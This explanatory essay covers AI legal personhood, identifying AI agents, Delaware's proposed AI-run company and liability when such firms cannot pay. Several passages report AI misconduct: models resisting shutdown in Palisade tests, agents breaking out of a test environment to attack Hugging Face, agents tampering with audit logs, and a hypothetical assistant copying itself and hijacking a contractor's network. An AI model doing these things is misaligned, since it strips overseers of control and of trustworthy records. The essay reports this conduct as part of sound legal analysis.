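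The sponsor in Utah, Representative Walt Brooks, accused environmentalists of using personhood "as a weapon". A colleague, Norm Thurston, feared complications such as guardianship. Opponents, who mostly wanted to protect the lake, replied that personhood lets someone represent a nonhuman interest in court, as it already does for companies. The Nonhuman Rights Project's *Complaint for Declaratory Relief* (2025) called the law vague and unconstitutional. A trial court dismissed the lawsuit that May as unsuitable for a court to decide, without ruling on whether the law was valid.

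The newer bills are aimed more at companies that blame their software. Representative Cody Maynard, who sponsored Oklahoma's bill, argued that AI should have no more rights than a hammer. In Public Radio Tulsa's *Oklahoma lawmaker proposes bill to prohibit AI from reaching personhood status* (2026), he gave the example of a self-driving car company that blames the car's AI for a crash. LegiPlex's bill-tracking page *Oklahoma House Bill HB3546* (2026) shows that the bill moved from the House to the Senate but lists no enactment. By June, Maynard was talking about bringing back new versions of some of his AI proposals, according to HPPR's *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order* (2026).

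Missouri's bill is the most explicit about property. KBIA's *Missouri legislators are concerned about artificial intelligence, want regulations* (2026) reports that the bill would declare AI nonsentient and make the owner or user responsible for any harm it causes. The Missouri Chamber of Commerce objected that unclear definitions would invite lawsuits and discourage investment. Ohio's House Bill 469 has similar prohibitions.

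Support for these bans may be becoming less partisan. By Liebman's count, Republicans voted 162 to 5 in favour and Democrats 34 to 3 against in the Idaho and Utah votes combined. But the Kentucky proposal comes from a Democrat, Representative Adrielle Camuel, as James reported in *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'* (2026).

Bans on AI personhood probably do little to stop companies from avoiding blame. Air Canada lost its chatbot case without any such law, and a company can still limit its losses by putting a risky AI system in a subsidiary with few assets. The bans also don't stop AI systems from controlling money, so a program can use a wallet as easily in Idaho, which has a ban, as in Massachusetts, which does not. They would matter more if another state let AI systems own property. Utah's statute would then bar its courts from recognising the AI system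 as the owner, and the courts would probably hear an argument about whether the US Constitution allows Utah to refuse.

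## How can a court or an insurer tell one AI system from another?

If a state let AI systems own property, its courts would have to work out which system owned what. Humans are easy to tell apart because each has one body, which can't be in two places at once. A company has no body, but its registration stays the same while its shareholders, managers and staff all change. An AI system has neither a single body nor a lasting registration. Its operator can copy it in seconds, run thousands of copies at once, switch to a newer model, add components from other developers or restore an old backup. Even a single conversation with a language model can move between chips in several data centres.

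Behaviour doesn't identify an AI system either. According to *AI Identity* (2026), an agent that receives the same prompt twice may act differently each time.

### One contract, two copies and an update

Suppose Dana's bookkeeping agent signs a one-year contract with a bakery in January. In March she makes two copies of the agent to cope with tax season, so three agents hold the same record of the contract. In June the developer replaces the model that all three use. In September one of the agents applies the wrong tax rate, and the tax office fines the bakery $20,000.

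Under present law Dana is liable, so nobody needs to work out how many AI agents there are. Without a person like Dana to hold liable, the debtor, the insured and the wrongdoer could each be the model's weights, a running instance, the account or the goal-directed system as a whole.

Identifying an agent by its weights would cover all three agents, since they use the same model. But thousands of unrelated agents use it too, and a travel-booking program should not be responsible for the bakery's tax return. The developer also replaces the weights halfway through the contract. *Binding Agent ID* (2025) proposes treating a program's exact code as its identity and tying it to an operator who has passed a biometric check. This would stop someone from secretly swapping Dana's program for another, but it would not distinguish identical copies, and an update would presumably create a new identity.

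An instance is a model together with one user's history, tools and memory, roughly a single long chat. If the instance is the debtor, only the January agent owes the bakery anything. The bakery might then have a contract with one agent and a complaint about another, and its debtor would disappear if somebody closed the session. Instances are more useful as evidence, because a log of what each one did could show whether, say, a malicious email had hijacked the agent that filed the return.

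The account that collects the bakery's fees is a better debtor. It survives the copying and the update, it would survive restoring a backup that erased all record of the January contract, and it holds money that a court could seize. But a different program could take over the account. The bakery would still have its claim, while an insurer that based its premium on three years without an error would be covering a program it knew nothing about.

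The goal-directed system is the best target for a penalty, because a fine only deters an agent if it interferes with the agent's goals. The three copies are effectively one system if each copy's goal is that the bakery's books are correct, but they are rivals if each copy's goal is to be the one that keeps the books. However, nobody can reliably read an agent's goals from its weights, and the June update may have changed the copies' goals.

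### Thin and thick identity

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) distinguishes "thin" identity, which connects an AI system's act to a human who may have to answer for it, from "thick" identity, which picks out the AI system itself as a lasting unit with coherent goals. These terms are unrelated to Brakel's thin and thick personhood.

They illustrate the problem with a household in 2030 that lets its AI assistant speed up the home internet. The assistant creates seventeen copies of itself and consults models from other companies. Three months later, the FBI calls because the home network has been using a defence contractor's connection. Some of the AI agents involved no longer exist, and nobody claims the one that approved the connection.

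Arbel and colleagues think that tracing an AI system's act to a human would often not be enough. If a Walmart employee murdered people, it would be perverse if the law could hold only Walmart liable, since the employee could have chosen not to kill them. Like an employer, a person who uses an AI agent cannot predict or check every decision it makes, and the agent would be much less useful if they had to.

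Arbel and colleagues use imaginary identical twins, Anna and Betty, to explain why penalties need thick identity. Anna gets the blame for everything Betty does. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna will not change Betty's behaviour. But if both twins are happy as long as either one gets what she wants, Anna might confess to Betty's crimes, or transfer her own money to Betty before a court can seize it. The law should treat the twins as two agents in the first case and as one in the second.

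Arbel and colleagues infer that at least some AI models extend self-interested concern to their copies. They cite tests by Palisade Research in which models that already resisted shutdown did so more often when the prompt said that the computer held their only copy. This is weak evidence, because the warning may simply have made the shutdown more prominent.

### The algorithmic corporation

Arbel and colleagues propose an "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, a company that AI systems would run and identified humans would own. The owner would give a managing program a private cryptographic key, and anything signed with that key would count as an act of the company. The manager could issue more limited tokens to other programs. For example, one token might let a copy read the bakery's invoices, and another might let a copy spend up to $100.

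If Dana's business were an A-corp, the company would sign the contract in January, issue tokens to the copies in March and still owe the bakery in September, whatever the developer changed in June. The signatures would show which token was used to file the return. The company couldn't get out of a signed contract by claiming that one of its programs had exceeded its authority, because the law would not recognise the program as a separate agent. This would remove many disputes about apparent authority.

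The more ambitious claim is that A-corps would develop thick identity on their own. Almost any goal requires money and computing power, and a managing program could lose both if it gave broad powers to a program with different goals. It would therefore share its main key only with programs whose goals matched its own, and give others tokens that were limited in scope or temporary. A-corps that gave the key to programs with different goals would waste money and eventually be unable to pay for computing power, so most of the survivors would be those whose programs worked towards the same ends.

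This is plausible as a tendency, but human companies can survive for decades while their managers fight each other. Creditors also bear part of the cost when an A-corp fails, so the bakery's owner could still lose money even if market selection eliminated her bookkeeper. The argument also works only for programs with lasting goals. An agent that has to reach a sales target by Friday has little reason to protect the company's money after that. Arbel and colleagues acknowledge that an owner who dislikes how the AI system uses the assets might also withdraw them and close the company.

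The A-corp is therefore more convincing as a debtor than as a coherent agent. Legally, it is like the account in the bookkeeping case, but with a registered owner and better records of who used it. It has the same drawback for insurers, because a new managing program would inherit the old one's clean record.

### What a register would contain

A client can check a bookkeeper's identity only if there is a reliable record of it. *AI Identity* reports that technical standards mostly treat agents as "workloads", meaning running software, and give them digital certificates. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) object in *Law at the Speed of AI* that current standards can show that an agent exists and has permission to use a system, but not who is legally responsible for it.

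*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving each instance of an AI system an ID that combines a unique identifier with information about the instance, which could include past incidents, safety certificates and the instance that created it. The paper compares the ID to an aircraft's tail number, which can be used to look up the aircraft's maintenance history. In the paper's example, the company running the AI system issues the ID. A digital signature shows who issued it, but an impostor could still attach a genuine ID to a different instance, so the ID must also be linked to the instance's output.

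Blycha and colleagues propose the Autonomy Under Law Architecture, which would register AI systems and data as "legal objects" tied to one or more identified legal persons. Software would check each act against the legal rules attached to the object. Their definition of an AI agent includes copies that agents make of themselves and groups of agents acting together, so Dana could not take her bookkeeper outside the scheme by copying it.

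| Scheme | What is registered | Who verifies it | What a counterparty can look up | Unregistered agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hadfield and Koh, registration route | An agent and the human or organisation that answers for it | Not specified | Not specified | Could not lawfully make contracts |
| Chan and colleagues | An instance | The company running it signs the ID, and a third party may vouch for the signature | Whatever is disclosed to them, such as past incidents | Keep access to services, perhaps with limits on use |
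| Arbel and colleagues | An A-corp, its human owners and its public keys | The state or an authority it appoints | Whether a key is valid and what it authorises | Eventually barred from significant public-facing activity |
| Blycha and colleagues | AI systems and data, tied to legal persons | An independent registry, whose governance is partly unsettled | Intended to show who is legally responsible | Organisations should not admit them |

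Instance IDs would help most in an investigation, while an A-corp register would help someone collect a debt. A legislature could combine the two by requiring each company to keep a list of its instances and model versions.

Any of these schemes could fail if the checkers were careless. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), a later paper led by Chan, gives the example of TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy practices, often without checking them. It cites Edelman's 2009 finding that websites with TRUSTe's certificate were significantly less trustworthy than those without one. A bad certificate for an AI bookkeeper could also be worse than none, because it would attract the operators with the most to hide.

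### Privacy, cost and evasion

Registration could link people to everything their agents do. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* warns that this could expose personal data to hackers and discourage whistleblowers. It suggests that an intermediary could hold the user's name and reveal it only when necessary, as internet providers do in criminal investigations. Arbel and colleagues draw a similar analogy to credit cards, where the shop checks the card but only the bank knows whose it is. Such anonymity is hard to reconcile with their plan for transparent ownership, because leaving the owner's name out of a transaction gives little privacy if anyone can look up who owns the A-corp.

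Arbel and colleagues estimate that each check would take only 100 to 300 milliseconds, and web browsers already perform billions of similar checks a day. Verifying owners and keeping the records current would take more work. Arbel and colleagues also suggest making businesses jointly liable if they fail to check an agent's credentials, which seems reasonable for a bank but excessive for a café that accepts table bookings. Chan and colleagues recommend starting with limited experiments and think IDs make most sense for uses such as financial transactions. Arbel and colleagues would accept a lighter system covering only high-risk areas.

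Open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, would make evasion easier. Even if a developer trained a model to present its credentials, a user could retrain it not to. Arbel and colleagues cite an open OpenAI model that users modified to remove most of its safeguards. Partly for this reason, they want banks and online platforms to check credentials instead of relying on agents to present them unprompted. A seller who prefers not to know whether an agent has credentials could still deal with it, and the checks wouldn't help a pedestrian hit by an AI-driven vehicle, who had no chance to make one.

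A more serious gap is that humans acting for themselves would face no new checks, so an unregistered agent could pretend to be human. If it used Dana's bank login, the bank would at least know whom to contact, but a website that asks only for an email address might be unable to trace anyone. Websites use puzzles to keep programs out, but Chan and colleagues expect that AI progress could make them ineffective.

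### Identities an agent can discard

A register is also of limited use if an agent can default under one name and return under another. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* describes a man who defrauded Spotify of millions of dollars by generating music and creating fake accounts to stream it. Arbel and colleagues expect registration fees and capital requirements to discourage people from creating many A-corps, which would also make it harder to split one business into several thinly funded companies. But they don't say how high these costs would have to be.

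A good reputation gives an agent something to lose. Suppose clients pay an established AI bookkeeper $200 a month but would pay an unknown one only $150. With 300 clients, the bookkeeper would lose $15,000 a month by starting again under a new name. If it took six months to regain their trust, it would lose $90,000, even if every client came back immediately at the lower rate. It would do better to keep its name and pay the bakery the $20,000. But if it had made the same mistake for all 300 clients and owed $6 million, it would lose less by abandoning its name and leaving the debts unpaid.

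This calculation assumes that agents cannot tamper with their records. Hadfield and Koh cite a theoretical model by Pei in which long-lived players can manipulate their records, and cooperation always breaks down. But permanent records could exclude a good agent for years because of one accident, and Hadfield and Koh raise the possibility of a market in which agents trade their records.

The best safeguard is a human owner who cannot easily change identity. If the register lists every A-corp that Dana has owned, a new client can see that the last one closed without paying the bakery. Dana could still pay a stranger to register the next one, but that would be riskier and more expensive than creating a new instance of the AI. Clients of a self-owning AI would instead need security that it could not take with it, such as a deposit held by someone else.

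## Could a company be run by an AI agent with no human manager?

An AI agent can already run a company in practice. *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (Quinn, 2026) describes a San Francisco shop, open since April 2026, where an agent called Luna chooses the stock, sets the prices and hires the staff. Suppose Dana forms a company for her bookkeeping business, keeps the title of manager and approves whatever an agent suggests. Legally, the company still has a human in charge. It is less clear whether Dana could give up her title, or give up the company altogether and leave the agent in control.

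### A company that nobody owns

Many American businesses are limited liability companies (LLCs), whose owners, called members, can set most of the company's rules in a contract called the operating agreement. In 2014 the legal scholar Shawn Bayern described how this freedom might put a program in control of a company with no members. Dana would form an LLC with herself as the only member, adopt an operating agreement that requires the company to follow the program's decisions, transfer the business to the LLC, and then resign. LLC statutes commonly dissolve a company after about 90 days without members, but Bayern argued that in some states the operating agreement can override this rule. The program would still not be a legal person, but it would control one, the LLC, which could own property, make contracts and sue.

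Lynn LoPucki, another law professor, found this possibility alarming. In *Algorithmic Entities* (2018) he predicted that companies controlled by programs would do best in crime and terrorism, where it helps to have nobody the police can arrest. He did not expect the states to stop them, because states compete for the fees that companies pay, and a state that turned such companies away might lose the money to another.

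In 2023 John Nay, who runs the legal-AI company Norm Ai, co-wrote an essay in *Science* making a related argument. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026), in *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*, summarise it as the view that nothing in several states' laws clearly prevents an AI agent from operating a company with no human in charge. This claim is cautious, since courts can refuse to allow what no statute clearly forbids.

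Scherer, among others, doubts that courts would accept a company without members. Legislators wrote the LLC statutes for companies with members, and a judge faced with an unpaid creditor would have good reason to look for whoever set the company up. Registrars might object before a case reached court. Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, Delaware's Secretary of State, said in 2025 that an AI agent probably could not start an LLC because of the "human touches" in the state's rules, Government Technology reported. A law-school clinic that designed an LLC for an AI system to run was also unsure that it would be viable everywhere, according to Brooklyn Law School's *BLIP Clinic Explores Law in the Age of AI* (2025).

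No court is known to have decided the question. The sceptics are probably right about what a court would do, but an ownerless company could trade for years before anyone sued it. Its first serious obstacle might be opening a bank account, since American banks generally ask a company to name a human who controls it.

Argentina's government wants to openly allow companies without shareholders. Its bill, sent to Congress in May 2026, would create a "non-human corporation" run by AI agents or robots. But The Next Web's *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans* (2026) cites legal analyses which found that even the most autonomous version needs a human representative to sign for it and a human promoter with unlimited liability for the company's obligations at formation. The promoter could therefore lose more than an ordinary shareholder.

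### One owner and an AI manager

A 2 June draft of the Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026) would create the Artificial Intelligence Company, or AIC, which would have an owner but no human manager. The bill's principal drafter is John Mark Zeberkiewicz, a corporate lawyer in Wilmington.

An AIC would have exactly one member, either a human or a Delaware business entity. If it lost its member, it would have to dissolve, and the operating agreement could not change this. That blocks Bayern's route to an ownerless company. The draft also prohibits an AIC from being the member of another AIC, but it does not expressly prohibit circular ownership. Suppose Dana owns an ordinary LLC that owns an AIC. If she gave the LLC to the AIC, each company would own the other and no human would own either. Officials could shut the AIC down as contrary to public policy,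 but a rule requiring a human at the top of every chain of ownership would be safer.

The manager has to be an AI agent, which the draft defines as software that pursues set goals "without routine human supervision or intervention". The agent acts for the AIC much as a human manager acts for an ordinary company. Under the draft, the AIC owns the assets and the agent owns nothing, whereas WHYY's *‘Not putting brakes on’* describes an agent that could own assets and file lawsuits. The draft lets only the member start a lawsuit in the AIC's name, so if a software supplier cheated the bookkeeping agent, the agent would have to ask Dana to sue.

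The member also has to appoint another AI agent within 30 days if the manager stops working, and must run the business in the meantime. Dana could stop managing the company day to day, but she would still need to know how to keep books.

### What the agent records and knows

The agent would have to document every action in a signed record. The draft does not define "action", so it is unclear whether each sales-tax lookup needs its own record or only the finished return does. Records have to last at least two years after the company leaves the state's test programme. But some creditors have three years to sue after a dissolved AIC publishes notice that it is closing, so the records could be deleted before those creditors sue.

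In *Quoine*, the majority had to ask what a programmer knew because his program could not know anything. Section 81-103 addresses this problem by presuming that an AIC and its agent know any fact that the agent holds or could derive from its structure, abilities and training. It also presumes that the agent intended its acts and any consequences that a prudent human would have foreseen.

These presumptions work well in the case of the café that accepted a year of bookkeeping for $24. If the café were an AIC, it could hardly claim that it didn't know the price was a mistake. But language models can derive a great deal from the enormous amounts of text they learn from. The bookkeeping agent could probably have worked out the correct sales-tax rate for the bakery, so a court might presume that it knew its return was wrong, which would make an honest error look deliberate. The AIC could presumably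 try to rebut this, but it is hard to say what evidence would show that a model could not have derived a fact. Fasken's *AI In The Boardroom E5* (2026), a law firm's commentary on the draft, also says it is uncertain how the presumptions would work in practice.

### Capital and the member's shield

The member has to provide enough cash, or securities that are nearly as good as cash, to make the AIC "adequately capitalized". This means meeting five conditions at once:

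- The AIC can continue as a going concern.
- It has sufficient capital for the businesses it is in.
- It can pay its debts as they fall due.
- Its total assets exceed its total liabilities plus a minimum capital amount. Liabilities include contingent ones, such as a lawsuit it may lose.
- Its cash and near-cash are at least equal to the minimum capital amount.

The Secretary of State would set the minimum. The draft contains no figure or formula, and it does not specify whether the minimum would be higher for a company that runs delivery vehicles than for one that does bookkeeping.

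In return, the member gets limited liability, so the AIC alone is responsible for its debts. Section 81-303 adds a protection aimed at AI agents. If the AIC was adequately capitalized at the time, a claimant cannot hold the member liable for the AIC's acts solely by arguing that the AIC was the member's tool or legal agent.

The exceptions are wider than most accounts of the draft suggest. The member is liable if it used the AIC for fraud or a "willful violation of law". The draft counts a violation as wilful even if the person merely should have known that the law prohibited that kind of conduct, which is normally a standard for negligence. The member is also liable if it let the AIC do business that the member knew, or should have known, was outside the company's stated purpose. And it remains responsible for its own conduct under other law, so if Dana carelessly gave the agent the wrong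 tax tables, the bakery could still try to sue her.

### A $6 million mistake

The shield matters most when the company cannot pay for a loss. Suppose Dana puts her business into an AIC with $140,000 in cash and $30,000 in liabilities, and the Secretary of State has set the minimum capital amount at $100,000. The agent then applies the wrong tax rate, either for the bakery alone or for all 300 clients, and each affected client has a valid claim for $20,000.

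| | Before the mistake | One claim | 300 claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assets, all in cash | $140,000 | $140,000 | $140,000 |
| Liabilities | $30,000 | $50,000 | $6,030,000 |
| Amount that assets must exceed | $130,000 | $150,000 | $6,130,000 |
| Extra capital needed | None | Just over $10,000 | Just over $5,990,000 |

The last row matters because section 81-402 requires the member to keep adding capital "as necessary to keep the AIC adequately capitalized". Under section 81-403, the member owes this money to the AIC, and the AIC's creditors can enforce the debt on its behalf. The draft sets no upper limit. Read literally, it would require the member to pay for the entire accident through the AIC, so limited liability would give the member very little protection.

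The member's best defence is section 81-303, under which membership alone does not make the member liable for the AIC's debts, even indirectly "by way of contribution or otherwise". The clients would reply that they are enforcing the member's own debt to the AIC. Adequate capital at the time of the mistake would defeat the argument that the AIC was the member's agent, but it would not clearly help the member here, because the duty to add capital doesn't depend on that argument.

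The member could also dissolve the AIC as soon as the claims arrived. The draft then limits the member's liability for remaining claims to whatever the AIC has distributed to the member since dissolution, which here would be nothing. The clients could answer that the member already owed the missing capital and that the AIC has to collect it before closing.

On the wording alone, the clients seem to have the better case, since a duty to add capital would be of little use if it ended when the company needed the money. But Zeberkiewicz compared the shield to that of "any limited liability company" when he spoke to Spotlight Delaware in June 2026, and a court might well doubt that the legislature meant to grant this protection in one section and remove it in another. According to Jenkins (2026), in *Alternative Entities*, the corporate-law scholar Ann Lipton has questioned whether the new form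 would provide the intended protection. The unlimited duty to add capital is a good reason to share her doubt.

Clients could also use the second condition for adequate capital to challenge the member's special protection against agency claims, arguing that a company with $140,000 never had enough capital for a business in which one error could cost $6 million. If a court agreed, the member would lose that protection, but the clients would still have to prove that the AIC had acted as the member's agent.

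Even if the clients won on every point, they might not collect much. The draft's general rules allow a human member, but its test programme admits only business entities, so Dana would have to hold her membership in the AIC through an LLC. The clients' $5.99 million claim would be against that LLC, and they normally couldn't take Dana's house to satisfy it. The LLC would have to show adequate capital when it applied, but the draft doesn't expressly require it to stay well funded afterwards.

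Another clause makes recovery even harder by requiring the AIC to reimburse its member for most amounts the member incurs in lawsuits because of its membership. The clause excludes amounts arising from disloyalty, carelessness or improper distributions, but not from a failure to add capital. Read literally, it would let the member pay $5.99 million into the AIC and then ask for it back. A court would probably refuse, but the drafters could prevent the argument by excluding failures to add capital too.

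The draft does not require insurance, though section 81-704 allows an AIC to buy cover for liability connected with being a member. The committee that admits companies can attach conditions to its approval, so it could presumably require a policy that pays outsiders. Fasken asks whether the law should require insurance or a guarantee from the parent company. The D&O Diary's *Brave New World*, a commentary on the draft, describes AICs as a new challenge for insurers that cover directors and officers, since an AIC need not have either.

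### The sandbox

AICs would exist only inside a regulatory sandbox, a programme in which companies can test a product under supervision with some rules suspended. An applicant would have to describe the risks to its customers and to everyone else, explain how it would close the business, and list the Delaware rules it wants suspended. It would also have to swear that it has the technical ability to terminate the agent.

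A committee with ten voting members would decide on each application, normally within 30 days. The members would include the Secretary of State, the Attorney General and the Chief Justice of the Delaware Supreme Court. If a state agency refused to suspend one of its own rules, the committee could not overrule it. Nobody could appeal the committee's decisions to a court. The Chief Justice's seat is awkward, because the Supreme Court might later hear appeals in disputes involving companies the committee had approved.

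An admitted company would have 24 months to complete its test. The programme would last 30 months, so a company admitted after the first six months presumably could not use all 24. The law would expire 36 months after enactment unless the legislature extended it. The draft does not explain what would then happen to creditors who still had time to sue.

AICs could test their products only with other businesses. Dana's AIC could keep the books of an incorporated bakery but not of a baker trading in her own name. Before dealing with the bakery, it would have to disclose:

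- who its member is, and its registration number
- that it has the new liability protections
- that Delaware does not endorse it
- when the test will end
- where to complain

The bakery would also be treated as having agreed that only Delaware's Court of Chancery can hear disputes over the transaction. A bakery in Oregon with a $20,000 claim might drop it rather than sue in Delaware.

These protections do little for outsiders. A pedestrian hit by an AIC's delivery robot would not have received any disclosure or agreed to any court's jurisdiction. In *Delaware's Artificial Intelligence Company*, the Innovation Attorney asks whether another state's courts would respect the shield if one of that state's residents sued. Courts usually let the state of incorporation decide when a company's owners are liable, but they developed that practice for companies run by humans. Missouri's bill on AI personhood,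 if passed, would forbid AI systems from managing companies.

The state could suspend a test immediately and order the AIC to dissolve, but that would help only if the member could stop the agent. In July 2026 a large group of OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Patrick Callahan, who chairs the Delaware subcommittee behind the draft, told WHYY that such incidents involve technical sandboxes, whereas Delaware is planning a legal one. He compared the two to a firewall and a fire code, and said nobody scraps the fire code when a fire gets through a wall.

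Delaware's sandbox would depend partly on the technical kind, although Callahan is right that the two are different. The state needs an agent that stops when told to, and it needs records that the agent has not altered. Fasken points to recent reports of agents manipulating records and audit logs, and asks how anyone could verify compliance if the agent can influence the evidence. The draft requires applicants to swear that they can terminate the agent, but not to demonstrate it.

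Some descriptions of the sandbox include safeguards that the June draft does not contain. Fasken describes limits encoded in the agent, which the agent must check before acting. The Innovation Attorney describes similar checks, along with lawyers' review of important transactions, as parts of Norm Ai's own compliance system. The committee could make these safeguards conditions of entry, but the draft does not require it to.

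### Who would want an AIC?

Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez argue that autonomous commerce will happen even if legislators ban it. Giving an agent a legal form, they say, would give people a defined party to sue and make the agent's conduct traceable. They expect the activity to move offshore or onto anonymous networks that courts cannot reach if the United States offers no such form. Werbach, in *Agents, Inc*, supports part of this argument. He thinks that existing tort, contract and agency law cannot alone close the accountability gap that AI agents create, and that the law needs ways to identify who is responsible and ensure that money is available.

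But the bakery can already sue an ordinary LLC like Dana's, whether Dana or an agent filed the return. In comments to Bloomberg Law that WHYY quoted, David Hoffman, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, called the AIC "a solution in search of a problem" and worried about "outsourcing liability". Callahan, however, told a June meeting of his subcommittee that agents are already trading and that no clear party is accountable when things go wrong, Spotlight Delaware reported. His point about accountability is mostly mistaken for supervised agents, since the law described earlier usually identifies the person who used the agent. It is stronger for agents whose users nobody can trace, but those users are unlikely to apply to a state committee.

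For many businesses, an AIC would be a worse choice than an LLC. An LLC already limits liability, without requiring a minimum amount of capital, a signed record of every action or uncapped further contributions. The AIC's main attractions are extra protection against agency claims and the chance to escape some state rules, which would appeal most to companies whose agents are likely to cause harm or conflict with existing regulation. Delaware may want to study exactly these companies, but the committee would have to be good at turning applicants away.

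Two law professors have criticized the plan. Christopher Bruner, who teaches business law at the University of Georgia, told WHYY that it lacked an overall way of dealing with the damage AI-governed companies might cause, and that nobody yet knew whom the committee would admit. Andrew Baker of the University of California told the *Financial Times* that he expected "an overly generous liability shield" without a well-developed justification, according to TechRadar's *This US state wants to let AI set up and run an entire business*. The draft excludes only banking by name. When Spotlight Delaware asked whether an AIC could run a small nuclear power plant, Zeberkiewicz chuckled and said "fair enough", then added that he didn't believe a company would do this in the real world.

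Patibanda-Sanchez rejects the charge that the AIC would let people avoid liability. She says the aim is to define who is liable when an agent misbehaves. The draft partly does this by making the AIC responsible and presuming that it knew what it was doing. But her argument would be stronger if the draft also specified who pays when the AIC runs out of money.

Delaware has a financial interest too. Company taxes and fees bring in more than $2 billion a year, about a third of the state's revenue, and Patibanda-Sanchez told a June meeting that a new type of company would be "really a huge benefit". The sandbox itself would add little to this. Each AIC would pay $1,000 a year, so a thousand of them would bring in $1 million, about 0.05% of what Delaware now collects from companies. Delaware would earn more if AICs spread after the test, and Patibanda-Sanchez has said she wants to move them into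 permanent law if it goes well. This is the competition between states that worried LoPucki, although Delaware would at least require AICs to have an owner and some capital.

### The dispute with Congress

On 26 October 2026, James Comer, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform, wrote to Delaware's governor, Matt Meyer. He was concerned that the proposal could protect powerful AI companies and their investors "from responsibility for reckless harmful actions". According to WHYY's *U.S. House Oversight Committee questions Delaware’s lack of transparency on AI-run companies*, he also feared that hidden interests could use state rules to lock out competitors. He asked for documents since January 2025, including "internal AI chat logs", by 9 November.

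Comer's complaint about secrecy has some basis. Norm Ai leads the public-private partnership developing the framework, and Nay announced the plan with the official whose office would run the sandbox. Patibanda-Sanchez declined to answer WHYY's questions about the relationship. Delaware Public Media's *Congressional oversight committee questions Delaware's work on Artificial Intelligence Companies* found that the state paid Norm Ai $10,000 for consulting in September. The sum is small, and Nay does not sit on the subcommittee. But the draft would exempt the records that companies submit to the sandbox from Delaware's freedom-of-information law, so outsiders would depend largely on the committee's reports to learn how the test went.

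Meyer's office said it was reviewing the letter. Three days later, Meyer asked why a Kentucky congressman was writing to him five days before an election, and said he would wait for "the political winds" to die down. No formal reply from Delaware is publicly known.

Some of the doubts come from within Delaware. State Representative Frank Burns, a Democrat, told Delaware Public Media that the liability protection would encourage companies to use riskier models. He also said Congress might take over corporate law, which would threaten the business the AIC is supposed to help. Representative Krista Griffith, who sits on the subcommittee, defended the draft as a controlled trial with strong protections. She said the subcommittee had finished its work but the state's wider AI Commission still had questions, so the draft had not gone to the governor or the legislature.

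At the start of December 2026, the AIC was still a proposal. According to Fasken's *IA Et CA* (2026), dated 3 December, legislators were expected to consider it when they returned in January 2027. Because the draft imposes a tax and fees, it would need the support of three-fifths of the members of each house.

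## Who pays when an AI-run company causes more harm than it can cover?

The victims usually pay, because limited liability protects the owners. Lawyers call a company judgment-proof when it has too few assets to pay the damages a court could award. This is also bad for safety, because a company has little reason to be careful when it has few assets to lose.

### The judgment-proof problem

*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell 1986) gives the example of a person with $30,000 in assets, who treats an accident that does $100,000 of damage exactly like one that does $30,000 because he loses everything either way. He will spend too little on preventing accidents as a result. Limited assets may also lead people or companies to take up activities they would avoid if they had to pay for all the harm. For example, an electric utility with $100 million in assets might build a nuclear plant that could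 cause billions in losses.

The mathematics is simplest in a later paper, Shavell's *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (2005). Let *x* be the cost of the care someone takes, *p(x)* the probability of an accident, which falls as *x* rises, and *h* the harm an accident does. Society does best when he chooses *x* to minimise

*x + p(x)h*

But someone with assets *y* can never pay more than *y*, so he minimises

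*x + p(x) min(y, h)*

When an injurer's assets (*y*) are less than the harm he would cause (*h*), extra care reduces the damages he expects to pay by less than it reduces the expected harm, so he takes too little care. The poorer he is, the less care he takes.

The problem is milder under a negligence rule, where people pay only for accidents they cause through carelessness, because enough care frees them from liability altogether. Under strict liability, they pay regardless of fault, so more care only reduces the chance of having to pay. Shavell shows that someone who is poor enough will still be careless under either rule. Such a person also has little reason to buy insurance voluntarily. If the man with $30,000 bought $100,000 of cover, 70% of his premium would pay for losses he would never have borne himself.

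*Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) finds that providers of AI legal services already present a "classic judgment-proof problem" because many are young companies with too little money to pay large damages. Their terms of service often limit what they owe. Customers who used the software because they couldn't afford a lawyer would also struggle to sue over its mistakes.

### A hundred small companies

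The people in Shavell's model happen to be poor, but the owner of an AI-managed company can deliberately leave it with few assets. Claudio Zucca of the European Investment Bank studies this possibility in a paper summarised in Legal Theory Blog's *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (2026). He treats AI personhood as giving each entity its own pool of assets and its owner limited liability, and asks when this is compatible with efficient care. His first concern is that AI entities cost almost nothing to create, so an owner can divide one business among many of them.

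Suppose Marcus runs 100 agents that control the boilers in office buildings. Each agent has a 0.1% chance per year of causing a fire that does $10 million of damage. A $200 alarm would halve one agent's risk for a year, preventing $5,000 of expected damage (0.05% of $10 million). Anyone who had to pay for the fires would buy the alarm.

If one company with $2 million of capital runs all 100 agents, a fire can cost Marcus at most $2 million. Each alarm reduces his expected losses by about $1,000, so he buys it. If he splits the business into 100 companies with $20,000 each, each alarm reduces his expected losses by only $10, so he skips it. He still has $2 million at stake in total, but he spends $20,000 less a year on alarms while expected fire damage rises by $500,000.

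Marcus doesn't need 100 companies. With 20 companies, each with five agents and $100,000, an alarm saves him only $50. This fits Zucca's finding that entities with a few units each keep most of the liability shield. It also makes registration fees a weak defence. At $1,000 per company, the annual tax Delaware proposes for AICs, moving from one company to 20 would cost Marcus an extra $19,000 a year but cut his expected liability from nearly $100,000 to about $10,000.

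Human owners were splitting businesses into separate companies to limit their liability long before AI. In *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1966), New York's highest court considered a man accused of running a taxi business through ten companies, most of them with two cabs and the minimum insurance of $10,000 per cab. The court held that these facts alone did not make him personally liable to a pedestrian whom one of the cabs had hit. Each company needs its own accounts and filings, but an AI agent could do that paperwork for a thousand companies.

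### One model behind all the companies

So far the fires have been independent. Zucca's second concern is that many AI entities run on the same model, so one defect can make them all cause harm at once. Suppose that each year there is a 0.1% chance that a defect makes all 100 boilers overheat on the same morning. The expected harm is still $1 million a year, but it now comes from a single possible loss of $1 billion.

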